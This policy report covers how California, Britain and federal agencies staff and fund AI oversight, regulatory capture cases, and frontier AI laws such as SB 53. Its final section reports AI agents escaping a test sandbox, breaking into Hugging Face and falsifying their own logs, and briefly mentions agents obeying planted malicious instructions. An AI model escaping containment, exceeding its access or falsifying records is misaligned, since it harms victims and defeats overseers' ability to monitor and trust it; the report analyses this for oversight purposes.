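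Checking incident data is work for a statistician. A hard-braking event is reportable, for example, when a car on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). An analyst with the raw speed log can check whether a company has left events out. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that companies report these events only under testing permits, and that the DMV used to learn about stalled driverless cars from social media and the news.

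Inspecting software takes a programmer who understands machine learning and vehicle control. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The committee's paper quotes an account of the federal investigation, which found that a diagnostic check could misread a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Nobody could have found that fault by reading a crash report. The DMV now requires commercial cars to record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years, but the data are useful only if an agency has someone who can interpret them.

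To question a company's engineers well, a regulator needs to know what records their system keeps. After the Cruise crash, the CPUC's analyst knew to ask for video. Someone who had built such systems would also have asked how the software classified the collision. The software had wrongly registered a side impact, which is why the car tried to pull over.

### Staff and money in California

In 2024 one senior analyst led the CPUC's autonomous vehicle programme, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2024). The commission had created the post to cover ride-hailing as well, but driverless cars took up all of the analyst's time. It asked for $210,000 a year for a second analyst so that each subject would have one, and the State of California included the new post in its 2024–25 budget. Other employees also work on driverless cars, including the analysts who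 dealt with Cruise, but one lead analyst is still a small number for a programme that runs permits, rulemakings and public consultation.

The CPUC has much more technical staff in areas where it has long inspected equipment. In the same budget round, it requested seven posts for rail transit, including inspectors of track, rail cars and signals, after the number of transit systems it oversees grew from 13 to 16. Federal grants may cover up to 80 percent of the cost. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the DMV handles the safety of driverless cars, but it suggests that a utilities commission can maintain engineering expertise when it has a clear inspection duty and steady funding.

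The California DMV's estimate is larger. Its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) puts the new rules' cost to the department at $2.4 million in the first year and $2.2 million a year afterwards, but doesn't divide the sum between staff and contracts. It puts companies' reporting costs at $6.8 million a year, about three times the state's cost of running the rules. The final rules dropped some of the reporting in that draft, so the companies' figure is probably too high now.

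The funding is also insecure. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Motor Vehicle Account, which the DMV shares with the highway patrol, was about to exhaust its reserves and would fall roughly $140 million short that year without help. Lawmakers covered the gap with one-time transfers from two environmental funds, and the administration said it would limit new work. The Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, asked for about $283,000 to help with the bill's study of driverless deliveries, though it had earlier called similar work minor enough to absorb.

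Hiring is another obstacle. The CPUC filled four permanent posts for processing payments to groups that take part in its proceedings, but could not fill two temporary ones. With the extra staff it settled 182 claims in 2023, up from 147 the year before, yet 110 of the 124 claims outstanding in February 2024 had waited at least 75 days, the legal limit. These were administrative jobs, and a temporary post for a machine-learning engineer would be harder to fill because technology companies pay far more than a state can.

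Professional boards mostly get technical advice from their own profession. The Medical Board of California, for example, pays practising physicians to review complaints. A physician can judge whether an AI system was right to renew a prescription, but usually cannot tell why it failed to ask about a symptom or whether the next version will do the same. Utah relied on outside testers and an independent evaluation for such questions.

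### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In March 2023, the United Kingdom's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out a national policy of relying on existing regulators. It asked bodies such as the medicines, financial and data protection regulators to apply five principles to AI within their existing powers. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. The government did not create an AI regulator or give the principles legal force. It argued that regulators who knew their own sectors could judge the risks better than a central body.

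In February 2024 the UK government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI expertise and tools, and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year with overheads, £10 million shared equally among ten regulators would pay for two specialists at each for five years.

*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had already found that regulators' readiness varied widely and proposed a shared pool of expertise. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, found that no regulator had clear responsibility for areas such as recruitment. Training existing staff would not have closed that gap. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10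 million clearly insufficient and suggested that ministers consider an industry levy to supplement or replace public money.

The general policy of relying on existing regulators left them with very unequal resources. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in 2024 that it had about 60 AI experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would handle much of the discrimination that AI might cause, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016. The gap is partly explained by funding, since Ofcom collects fees from the companies it regulates while the equality commission depends on a government grant. Ofcom had also just taken on major new duties under the Online Safety Act.

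The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, so the 2023 approach remained largely in place. In October 2025 ministers proposed "AI Growth Labs", in which companies could test products under supervision while the government relaxed particular rules, much as Utah does.

Britain's experience is good evidence that making an existing body responsible for AI doesn't give it the skills to regulate AI. It is weaker evidence of harm, because nobody has measured whether people were less protected than they would have been under a new agency. That agency would have had to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

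### Federal agencies with AI duties

American federal agencies have had similar trouble with AI duties set by the President and Congress. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford tracked 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Using public information, they could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some agencies that were demonstrably using machine learning.

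The true share was probably higher, because public information misses work that an agency did but never announced. Most of the duties also concerned the government's own use of AI, not the regulation of companies. But an agency that cannot publish a list is unlikely to be able to review a safety case, which is far harder.

A later effort, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, went better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements and reported in September 2024 that agencies had met all of them. The order set short deadlines and came with a hiring campaign that had brought in more than 200 AI specialists by the summer of 2024. The deadlines and recruitment evidently helped, but capacity that depends on an executive order can lose its backing as soon as a president revokes the order,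 as President Trump did in January 2025.

### Ways to add expertise

A company applying for a California deployment permit pays $3,275, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. The DMV left its fees unchanged in the new rules. At the CPUC's price of $210,000 a year for an analyst, the application fee covers about 32 hours of work, which is very little for reviewing a safety case with fourteen required elements.

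Other Californian programmes set fees to cover the cost of the work. The Air Resources Board runs a voluntary registration scheme for portable engines, and when applications took more staff time than expected, it raised fees to fund three more posts. An agency needs staff before it has permit holders to charge, so for its new corporate climate disclosure programme, the board proposed borrowing from another state fund and repaying the loan from fees later. Fee income also falls when companies leave. The number of companies testing self-driving vehicles with safety drivers in California has dropped from a peak of 58 to 36.

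Outside reviewers suit rare and specialised questions. The CPUC hires bankruptcy lawyers because its own attorneys lack that expertise and seldom need it. The DMV may consult outside experts on a safety case, and it previously hired transport researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, to help with its early rules.

An agency that hires outside reviewers still has to manage them. For AB 33, a bill that would have banned driverless deliveries to homes and businesses, the DMV estimated that a five-year study of the technology would cost $500,000 a year for technical experts, $250,000 for a project management contractor and $475,000 for its own staff. That is $1.45 for coordination, oversight and finishing the report for every dollar spent on experts. The agency also loses much of what the experts learn when the contract ends, and the best-qualified experts may depend on industry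 for other work.

**A shared technical office.** Several regulators can share one technical team. Malta created a Digital Innovation Authority to audit technology, starting with blockchain and later adding AI. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Authority's audits are voluntary unless a sector's own regulator requires one. The financial regulator required them for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national Covid-19 tracing app.

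In California, such an office could examine driving software for the DMV and a prescribing system for the medical board. A state without such an office could ask for help from CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Specialists would have enough work to keep their skills current, which a medical board with one AI case a year could not offer. However, each regulator would still need someone who knows when to ask for help and what to do with the answer, and a crash investigation would have to compete with other agencies' requests for the office's time. Malta's example is only modest evidence that the model works, because the authority's chair and chief executive helped write the account.

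**Secondments.** A regulator can borrow a specialist from a university, another agency or a company for a year or two. Federal law already lets federal, state and university employees work temporarily at each other's institutions. Borrowing is quick, and the lender sometimes pays part of the salary. It works better for writing the first review procedures than for running them, since the specialist may leave before the first permit holder asks for a larger domain. Specialists on loan from companies also have a conflict of interest.

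Existing bodies can build much more technical capacity if the state pays for it. The California Air Resources Board tests vehicles itself, in a Southern California building with a chemistry laboratory and more than 400 employees. Running and maintaining the building alone was due to cost $9.6 million a year from 2026–27, more than four times the DMV's estimate for all its new driverless car rules. Lawmakers do not always want to pay for technical work. California's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, a 2026 bill, originally required the highway patrol to certify technicians who attend to stranded driverless cars and to approve the cars' override systems. The patrol estimated that it would need 61 staff and about $17 million a year. In May lawmakers removed the certification duty.

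### What a fee would pay for

The Air Resources Board's climate disclosure programme provides a reasonable estimate of what a specialist post costs. Its full budget was $13.9 million a year for 42 posts, including $4.3 million for contracts. Without the contracts, each post costs about $230,000. The table spreads that cost over the 36 companies with permits to test with a safety driver, assuming each pays the same annual fee.

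| Annual fee per company | Total | Specialist posts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,275 | $118,000 | 0.5 | Today's deployment application fee, if every company paid it yearly |
| $25,000 | $0.9 million | 4 | |
| $61,000 | $2.2 million | 10 | DMV's estimate of its yearly cost under the new rules |
| $100,000 | $3.6 million | 16 | |
| $278,000 | $10 million | 43 | Yearly funding that voters set for California's privacy agency |

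The last row shows what a new agency can cost. In 2020 California's voters passed Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency and gave it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, after a smaller sum in the first year. A new agency has to pay for its own board, lawyers and computer systems from that budget, so it would have fewer than 43 specialists. An existing body already has most of these, and could hire about 16 specialists for a little over a third of the money. But the privacy agency covers businesses across the whole economy, and a regulator with a comparable remit for AI would need more than 16 specialists.

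The size of the team depends on salaries. If a machine-learning engineer costs twice as much as an Air Resources Board employee, a $100,000 fee pays for eight people. That is still enough for two or three safety engineers, a few software specialists and one or two statisticians, probably the smallest team that could review a safety case without relying on the company's explanation of it.

A flat fee is hard on small companies. Waymo could easily pay $100,000 a year, but a start-up with three test cars might stop testing in California, and the others would then have to pay more. A charge per trip would scale with the size of the business. Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, so 30 cents a trip would raise about $3.6 million a year. But almost all of it would come from one company, and suspending that company's permit would cut off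 the regulator's income when its investigators were busiest. A moderate flat fee, a smaller charge per trip and a reserve of a year's costs would reduce that risk.

Whatever its form, the fee should go into a separate account, like the transport regulation account that pays for the CPUC's new analyst. If it went into the Motor Vehicle Account, it could easily be spent on that account's general deficit. The fee would also have to stay close to the cost of regulation, because California's constitution treats a larger one as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Legislature.

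## Guarding against capture

Short-staffed regulators can find people who understand driverless cars at the companies that build them. In December 2021 Governor Newsom appointed John Reynolds, a lawyer at Cruise, as one of the CPUC's five commissioners. Reynolds brought knowledge that the agency would otherwise have struggled to hire, but he also had ties to a company whose permits the commission was about to rule on.

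The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. An agency's rules can be worth millions to an established company, for instance by keeping out rivals, while each customer loses only a little. Companies therefore organise to shape the rules, and most customers don't. Capture in this sense doesn't require bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a future AI regulator could also be captured without bribery, because its staff would find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than they do.

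Regulators may come from the industry or hope to work there later. Company executives may talk privately to the regulators who decide their cases, or donate to the politicians who appoint those regulators. Members of professional boards practise the trade they regulate.

Dependence on company information is the hardest of these to detect. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses may have sent better evidence, so the pattern alone does not prove capture. Manufacturers likewise won many changes to the California DMV's 2025 draft, some of them for good reasons.

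### PG&E's private messages to the CPUC

A gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, on 9 September 2010 and killed eight people. Over the next four years, while the California Public Utilities Commission investigated the company and set its rates, PG&E executives repeatedly discussed open cases with commissioners in private. Michael Peevey, the commission's president from 2002 to 2014, had previously been president of another utility, Southern California Edison.

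In January 2014 Brian Cherry, PG&E's vice president for regulatory relations, emailed Peevey, Commissioner Michel Florio and Peevey's former chief of staff about the choice of judge for a gas rate case, according to SFBay's *Judge-shopping costs PG&E $1 million*. PG&E got the judge it preferred, ABA Journal's *Regulator fines utility $1.05M over emails lobbying for preferred administrative judge* reports. The company disclosed the emails that September and fired Cherry. In November the commission fined PG&E $1.05 million and made its shareholders cover the cost of the resulting delay, a cost that could have reached $400 million. Peevey and Florio did not vote.

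A wider investigation covered eight proceedings. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision on Joint Motion of the City of San Bruno* (2017), a judge's proposed decision, PG&E and its opponents sorted 180 communications into three groups. In 135, PG&E employees had mostly forwarded material such as an analyst's report or a news article. Another 24 mainly concerned PG&E's activities, and many of these described conversations. The other 21 mentioned meetings or meals but gave little detail. This friendly, routine contact made it easy to mention a pending case.

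PG&E admitted breaking the contact rules and agreed to an $86.5 million settlement, most of which was money it would not collect from customers. Judge Robert Mason, who later heard the Cruise case, called the conduct "flagrant and pervasive" and proposed raising the part paid to the state from $1 million to $12 million. The commission approved a settlement in April 2018, and Utility Dive reported a final total of $97.5 million.

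Peevey did not seek another term. In January 2015 state agents searched his home and found notes on stationery from a Warsaw hotel. He had met an Edison executive there in 2013 and discussed who should pay for the closure of the San Onofre nuclear plant. No charges had followed by the end of 2015 (Los Angeles Times, 2015), and the criminal inquiry was still unresolved in 2018 (CalMatters, *Nuclear plant deal leaves several loose ends*, 2018). That year the parties renegotiated the San Onofre settlement and cut the customers' share by about $775 million. This is the closest available estimate of what the private dealings cost the public, though nobody can know what the parties would have agreed without them.

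### FirstEnergy's payment to Ohio's chief regulator

In Ohio, the influence began before the regulator took office. In January 2019, the electricity company FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer who had worked for it for years. The next month, Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. Prosecutors say Randazzo then did the company favours, including helping to draft a law that bailed out two nuclear plants, according to the Associated Press's *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives*.

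Randazzo resigned as chairman in November 2020, days after the FBI searched his home. In July 2021 FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million federal penalty and admitted making the payment in return for official favours. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges and died in April 2024, before any trial.

The state also charged FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and a former senior vice president, Michael Dowling. Signal Ohio's *Ex-FirstEnergy executives' bribery case ends in mistrial* reports witnesses' testimony that company lawyers had advised against the payment. The defence argued that the payment was for legal services and that Randazzo was not yet a public official, according to WOUB's *The corruption case against former FirstEnergy executives is turned over* (2026). The jury deadlocked in March 2026, and a grand jury reindicted both men that June, according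 to the Ohio Attorney General's *Former FirstEnergy Executives Reindicted on Public Corruption Charges* (2026). The company has admitted the bribe, but no court has convicted anyone of paying or taking it.

Rules on private contact would not have caught this, because the money changed hands before the appointment. Financial disclosure might have, but it depends on people filling out the forms honestly, and the new indictment alleges that the defendants used false ones to hide the scheme. Federal investigators, who were independent of both the commission and the company, brought the case to light.

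### A former Cruise lawyer's vote on Cruise

Commissioner John Reynolds worked at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) from 2013 until he joined Cruise in 2019, according to the CPUC's *Commissioner John Reynolds*. On 10 August 2023, he voted to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Mission Local reported that each permit passed three to one, with Genevieve Shiroma against and Karen Douglas absent.

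Before the vote, Consumer Watchdog (2023), an advocacy group, demanded that Reynolds withdraw from the Cruise decision and pointed out that Reynolds had withdrawn from a Cruise vote in 2022. California's Political Reform Act probably explains the difference. It bars officials from decisions that could affect their own finances, including decisions that could affect anyone who has paid them $500 or more in the previous 12 months. Cruise's salary payments to Reynolds fell within that period when the commission voted on the company's first permit in June 2022, but by August 2023 more than 19 months had passed since Reynolds's appointment. The commission said that Reynolds was allowed to vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a partisan outlet, and the dates support that.

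The law did not require Reynolds to withdraw, but there was a good case for doing so. A 12-month test covers money but not friendships, pride in one's former work, or the risk that a later decision will reflect on the commissioner's own advice. Reynolds faced that last risk because he had been Cruise's lawyer while it was seeking permits. The two-year wait for utility executives did not apply, because Cruise was a passenger carrier.

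There is little evidence that Reynolds's earlier job at Cruise changed how he voted. Reynolds also supported Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, and two commissioners who had never worked for Cruise voted the same way. Reynolds said there was not yet the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed in their potential to improve safety. Still, Reynolds's vote may have mattered, because without it only two of the five commissioners would have backed the Cruise permit, and the decision might have had to wait for Commissioner Douglas's vote.

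After Cruise lost its permits that autumn, the Teamsters (2023), a union that represents drivers, called for Reynolds to resign. The union argued that Reynolds must have known about Cruise's problems, but offered no proof. It had its own interest in keeping driverless cars off the road, which shows that organised groups other than companies also put pressure on regulators.

### Boards whose members regulate their own trade

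A conflict of interest on a professional board may affect most of the members at once, so asking one of them to withdraw does not help. The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began to offer cheap teeth whitening. Most of the board's dentists earned fees from whitening, and from 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters ordering competitors to stop. The letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the competitors stopped, although state law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry.

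In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the board was not immune from antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission had treated the board's conduct as an agreement among competitors to keep others out. Federal antitrust law does not normally apply to a state's own decisions, but the Court held that a board on which practitioners hold a controlling share has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not work in the trade. The dissenting justices warned that it was unclear what a "controlling" number was, and that states would find it harder to recruit practitioners.

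The ruling matters for AI because a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice competes with the doctors or lawyers on a licensing board. A board of physicians that ordered an AI company to stop renewing prescriptions would risk an antitrust suit unless a state official had reviewed the order. Pennsylvania's medical board avoided much of that risk by asking a court to stop Character Technologies, leaving the decision to a judge.

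Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, counted 1,790 licensing boards in the United States for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). Allensworth found that statutes require practising members of the trade to hold a majority on 1,515 of them, or about 85 percent. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth attended board meetings, mostly in Tennessee, over several years. The boards were often strict with people trying to enter a trade and lenient with colleagues who had harmed clients.

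Observations from one state cannot show how often this happens nationally. But if the pattern holds, a board might move quickly against a chatbot and slowly against a doctor who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day without reading them. The second case may be more dangerous, because the doctor's signature falsely reassures patients. A state could reduce both problems by sending AI complaints to a panel with a majority of public members and using practitioners only as advisers.

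### What the studies of commissioners show

*Who's controlling our energy future?* (Heern, 2023), the largest study of who becomes a utility commissioner, covers all 818 people who served in the 50 states from 2000 to 2020. Of the 805 whose earlier careers Heern found, about 42 percent had worked in utility regulation, 33 percent had held elected office and 25 percent had worked in the industries they came to regulate, with some in more than one group. The share from industry nearly doubled over the period, from 15 to 28 percent.

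Heern could trace what 473 of the commissioners did afterwards, and half of them took work in or close to the industries they had regulated. Many of the untraced commissioners had retired or had no record online. The true share would be about 29 percent if none of the untraced commissioners took such work, and 71 percent if all of them did. It is probably nearer the lower end, because retired people are harder to find.

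None of this shows how the commissioners voted. The study counts a year at a utility the same as a career there, and Heern says nobody has yet tested whether these backgrounds affect policy. Industry experience may also make a commissioner harder to fool. After scandals in the late 2000s, Florida's governor appointed a newspaper editor and a county accountant to break the commission's ties with utilities. The share of appointees with experience in utility regulation later fell from 75 to 40 percent.

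Van Orden's *Power Play* measures how political donations affect regulators' decisions. In 2005, a change in federal law let electricity companies donate company money to state politicians in 30 states, while 20 states continued to forbid it. Commissions in the 30 states then allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money about 0.4 percentage points higher than elsewhere. That was worth about $4 million a year to each utility, while its donations rose by about $46,000. A gain of $87 for each extra dollar donated is surprisingly large, and utilities may have increased other lobbying at the same time. The effect was stronger where legislators helped choose commissioners, which is consistent with donations influencing commissions through politicians. A study of insurance companies by Alexander Fouirnaies and Anthony Fowler found no such benefit from looser donation rules.

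Electing commissioners does not remove the risk of capture. In nine states that elect them, fossil fuel and utility interests gave about $13.5 million over ten years, or 35 percent of all donations of $250 or more, according to Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?*. Donations do not necessarily determine how a commissioner votes, though. Bob Anthony of Oklahoma received 65 percent of his donations of that size from these interests, yet he was often the only commissioner to vote against the utilities.

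These studies work because a utility's allowed return is a number that researchers can compare across states. A decision to let a driverless taxi onto a freeway has no such measure, so capture of an AI regulator would be harder to detect.

### One industry or many

Opponents of a new AI agency often say that a regulator that oversees a single industry is easier to capture. The R Street Institute's 2023 article *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues, without offering data, that such an agency and its industry share an interest in avoiding disruption, so established AI companies would use the rules to burden their rivals.

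History gives only limited support to the claim that a broad remit protects a regulator from capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated only airlines and admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and 1978. But the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated both railways and trucking, also restricted new truckers and kept prices up, which benefited the established companies in both industries. Peevey and Randazzo each led a commission that covered electricity, gas, telephones, water and some transport, and that breadth did not protect either commission.

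Regulating several industries helps an agency resist capture when one of them has a reason to oppose another. At the CPUC, taxi drivers and unions oppose Waymo, and Waymo and Tesla oppose each other, so commissioners hear arguments that no single company would volunteer. A utility asking for higher rates often faces no rival. Having a well-funded opponent probably matters more than the number of industries an agency regulates, and an AI-only agency could have one too if large and small developers wanted different rules.

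The usual reply to the R Street argument is that an existing agency would neglect AI companies because they would be a minor part of its work. The CPUC's reliance on a single lead analyst for driverless cars is some evidence for this. Few commissioners build a career on a minor subject and few journalists follow it, so the analyst may hear mainly from the companies.

Neglect also has some benefits. A commission that draws most of its fees from electricity and gas companies can suspend a robotaxi permit without endangering its budget, and its members are less likely to hope for a job at an AI company. A small programme inside an old agency is therefore less exposed to capture through money and careers. It is more exposed to capture through information, so its most important protections are independent expertise and well-prepared opponents.

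### Contact rules and recusal

The table gives the CPUC's rules on private contact with decision makers at the time PG&E broke them. A 2016 law changed some details starting in 2017.

| Type of proceeding | Private contact | Duty to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against a company | Prohibited | Does not arise |
| Setting one company's rates | Allowed with three days' notice and the same opportunity for other parties | Within three working days |
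| Making policy for a whole industry | Allowed without restriction | None |

The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) rules on contact with decision makers were strictest where a single company's money was at stake and did not apply where the commission wrote policy. A rulemaking on driverless cars would ordinarily count as policy, although its decisions govern every later permit. The rules also defined a decision maker as a commissioner or one of certain judges, which excluded the staff who approve most of Waymo's expansions. Moving decisions from commissioners to staff therefore takes them further outside the rules. The CPUC could require staff to publish a log of their meetings with permit applicants at very little cost.

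The PG&E case is mixed evidence for rules on private contact with regulators. The rules gave the commission a clear basis for a penalty, and it later banned PG&E's private meetings on rates for a year. But the violations went on for four years and came to light partly because the city of San Bruno pursued the commission's emails, so contact rules work only if outsiders can get the records.

Recusal removes a commissioner's vote but not any informal influence they have. On a small commission it also leaves few people to decide, as when the withdrawal of Peevey and Florio left three. No study appears to have measured its effect. A rule requiring commissioners to recuse themselves from all decisions about a former employer during their first term would have settled the Reynolds dispute in advance.

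More is known about laws that limit the jobs regulators can take after leaving office. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 in states that adopted such laws at different times. Industrial prices fell relative to their trend for a few years, while prices for households and shops did not change. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. An AI regulator that already struggles to hire engineers might lose more from a strict ban than it gained.

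### A public advocate and paid participants

The safeguard with the best evidence is the public advocate, an office that argues for customers before a commission. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied 1,349 reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower than those in states without one, which cost the average utility $7.9 million a year. The average advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

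States that created an advocate may have differed in other ways, but the researchers followed states over time and used statistical methods meant to account for that. The effect is about the same size as the one Van Orden found for donations, but in the opposite direction. An advocate gives commissioners evidence that they must answer in writing, because a court can overturn a decision that ignores it. This directly addresses commissioners' dependence on the company's information.

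On its face, the mandate of California's Public Advocate's Office doesn't cover driverless taxi passengers or the pedestrians a taxi might hit. San Francisco's agencies did much of the work of representing them in 2023 at the city's expense, though they could not see the redacted data. The Legislature could extend the office's mandate to cover both groups and give it the same access to confidential reports that the commission's staff have.

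California also has a programme, called intervenor compensation, that covers the costs of members of the public who take part in the commission's cases. A customer or group can recover reasonable fees for its lawyers and experts if it made a substantial contribution to the commission's decision and taking part without compensation would have caused it significant financial hardship. The utility pays these fees and recovers the money from its customers. This lets a group hire an engineer to challenge a company's figures.

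Groups are paid only after the decision, so they must cover their own costs for months or years, and a backlog of claims lengthens the wait. A group that argues well but persuades nobody may get nothing. The statute covers proceedings about electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, which leaves out driverless taxis, and it excludes most local governments. No study comparable to the one on advocates has measured the statute's effect on decisions. Extending the statute to autonomous vehicles is still sensible, because disability groups and taxi drivers have relevant knowledge but little money for expert witnesses.

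### Two regulators checking each other

A company that needs permission from two agencies has to influence both. In 1999, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed formally that dividing a regulator's information between two bodies can make collusion harder, because neither knows enough to promise the company much. A second agency provided such a check after Cruise's 2023 crash. CPUC staff learned from the DMV that a longer video of the crash existed, and the DMV's suspension then stopped a service the CPUC had approved.

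Divided authority also gives each agency a reason to leave hard questions to the other. According to Consumer Watchdog, Reynolds argued at the August 2023 vote that safety was a matter for the DMV. That was a fair account of the law, but it was also convenient for a commission that did not want to weigh the fire department's complaints. The governor appoints the DMV's director and every CPUC commissioner, so the two agencies are less independent of each other than they look. Cities would be a more independent check because voters elect their leaders separately, but California gives cities no vote on either permit.

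## Adapting permits to frontier AI

As of December 2026, no American state requires a permit to train, test or release a frontier model, but several existing offices collect information from frontier developers. These offices faced their first serious incident in the summer of 2026.

### What existing offices already do

California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to publish and follow a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they would prevent one. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage.

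Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, every three months or on another schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office can review these reports and pass them to other officials, but it cannot inspect or fine a company, or restrict a model.

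Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the Act, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, for which $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A smaller developer that hid an incident would face no penalty under the Act. The Act also bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, which gives San Francisco even less say over OpenAI than it has over Waymo.

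Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, the change that mattered most in 2026.

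There are few results to judge. The first annual summary of incidents, which will not name companies, is due on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, Mission Local reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes the law as relying on companies' expertise while giving officials the means to check their claims. It concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and two other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the office and the companies are already hiring from the same small set of people.

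New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, and CalMatters (2025) cites a report that lawmakers would largely rewrite it in 2026 to match California's wording. The office can write rules and charge developers for its costs. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

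The federal equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. The government announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release. It has shown that it can do technical work. In September 2025 it found that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But the agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no licensing power. In November 2026 a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress.

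### Who could have learned of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and falsified some of their own logs.

No state office learned of the breach through a required report. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models had caused it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

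KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The statute is less clear, because it excludes tests from only one of its four categories of incident, the one covering a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Even there, it excludes only tests designed to produce deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Because the agents falsified logs, OpenAI arguably had to report the deception if it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. No court has considered the question. In practice, the company decides first whether it has to report, and the office agreed with the outcome in this case.

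The table shows what each body could have done in July.

| Body | Could it have learned of the incident? | Could it have ordered a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Only if OpenAI judged it reportable | No |
| California Attorney General | By subpoena, after the news was public | Only through a court |
| New York's frontier AI office | No, because its law was not yet in force | No |
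| CAISI | Only if OpenAI chose to tell it | No |
| CPUC and DMV | No, because they do not regulate the testing of models | No |

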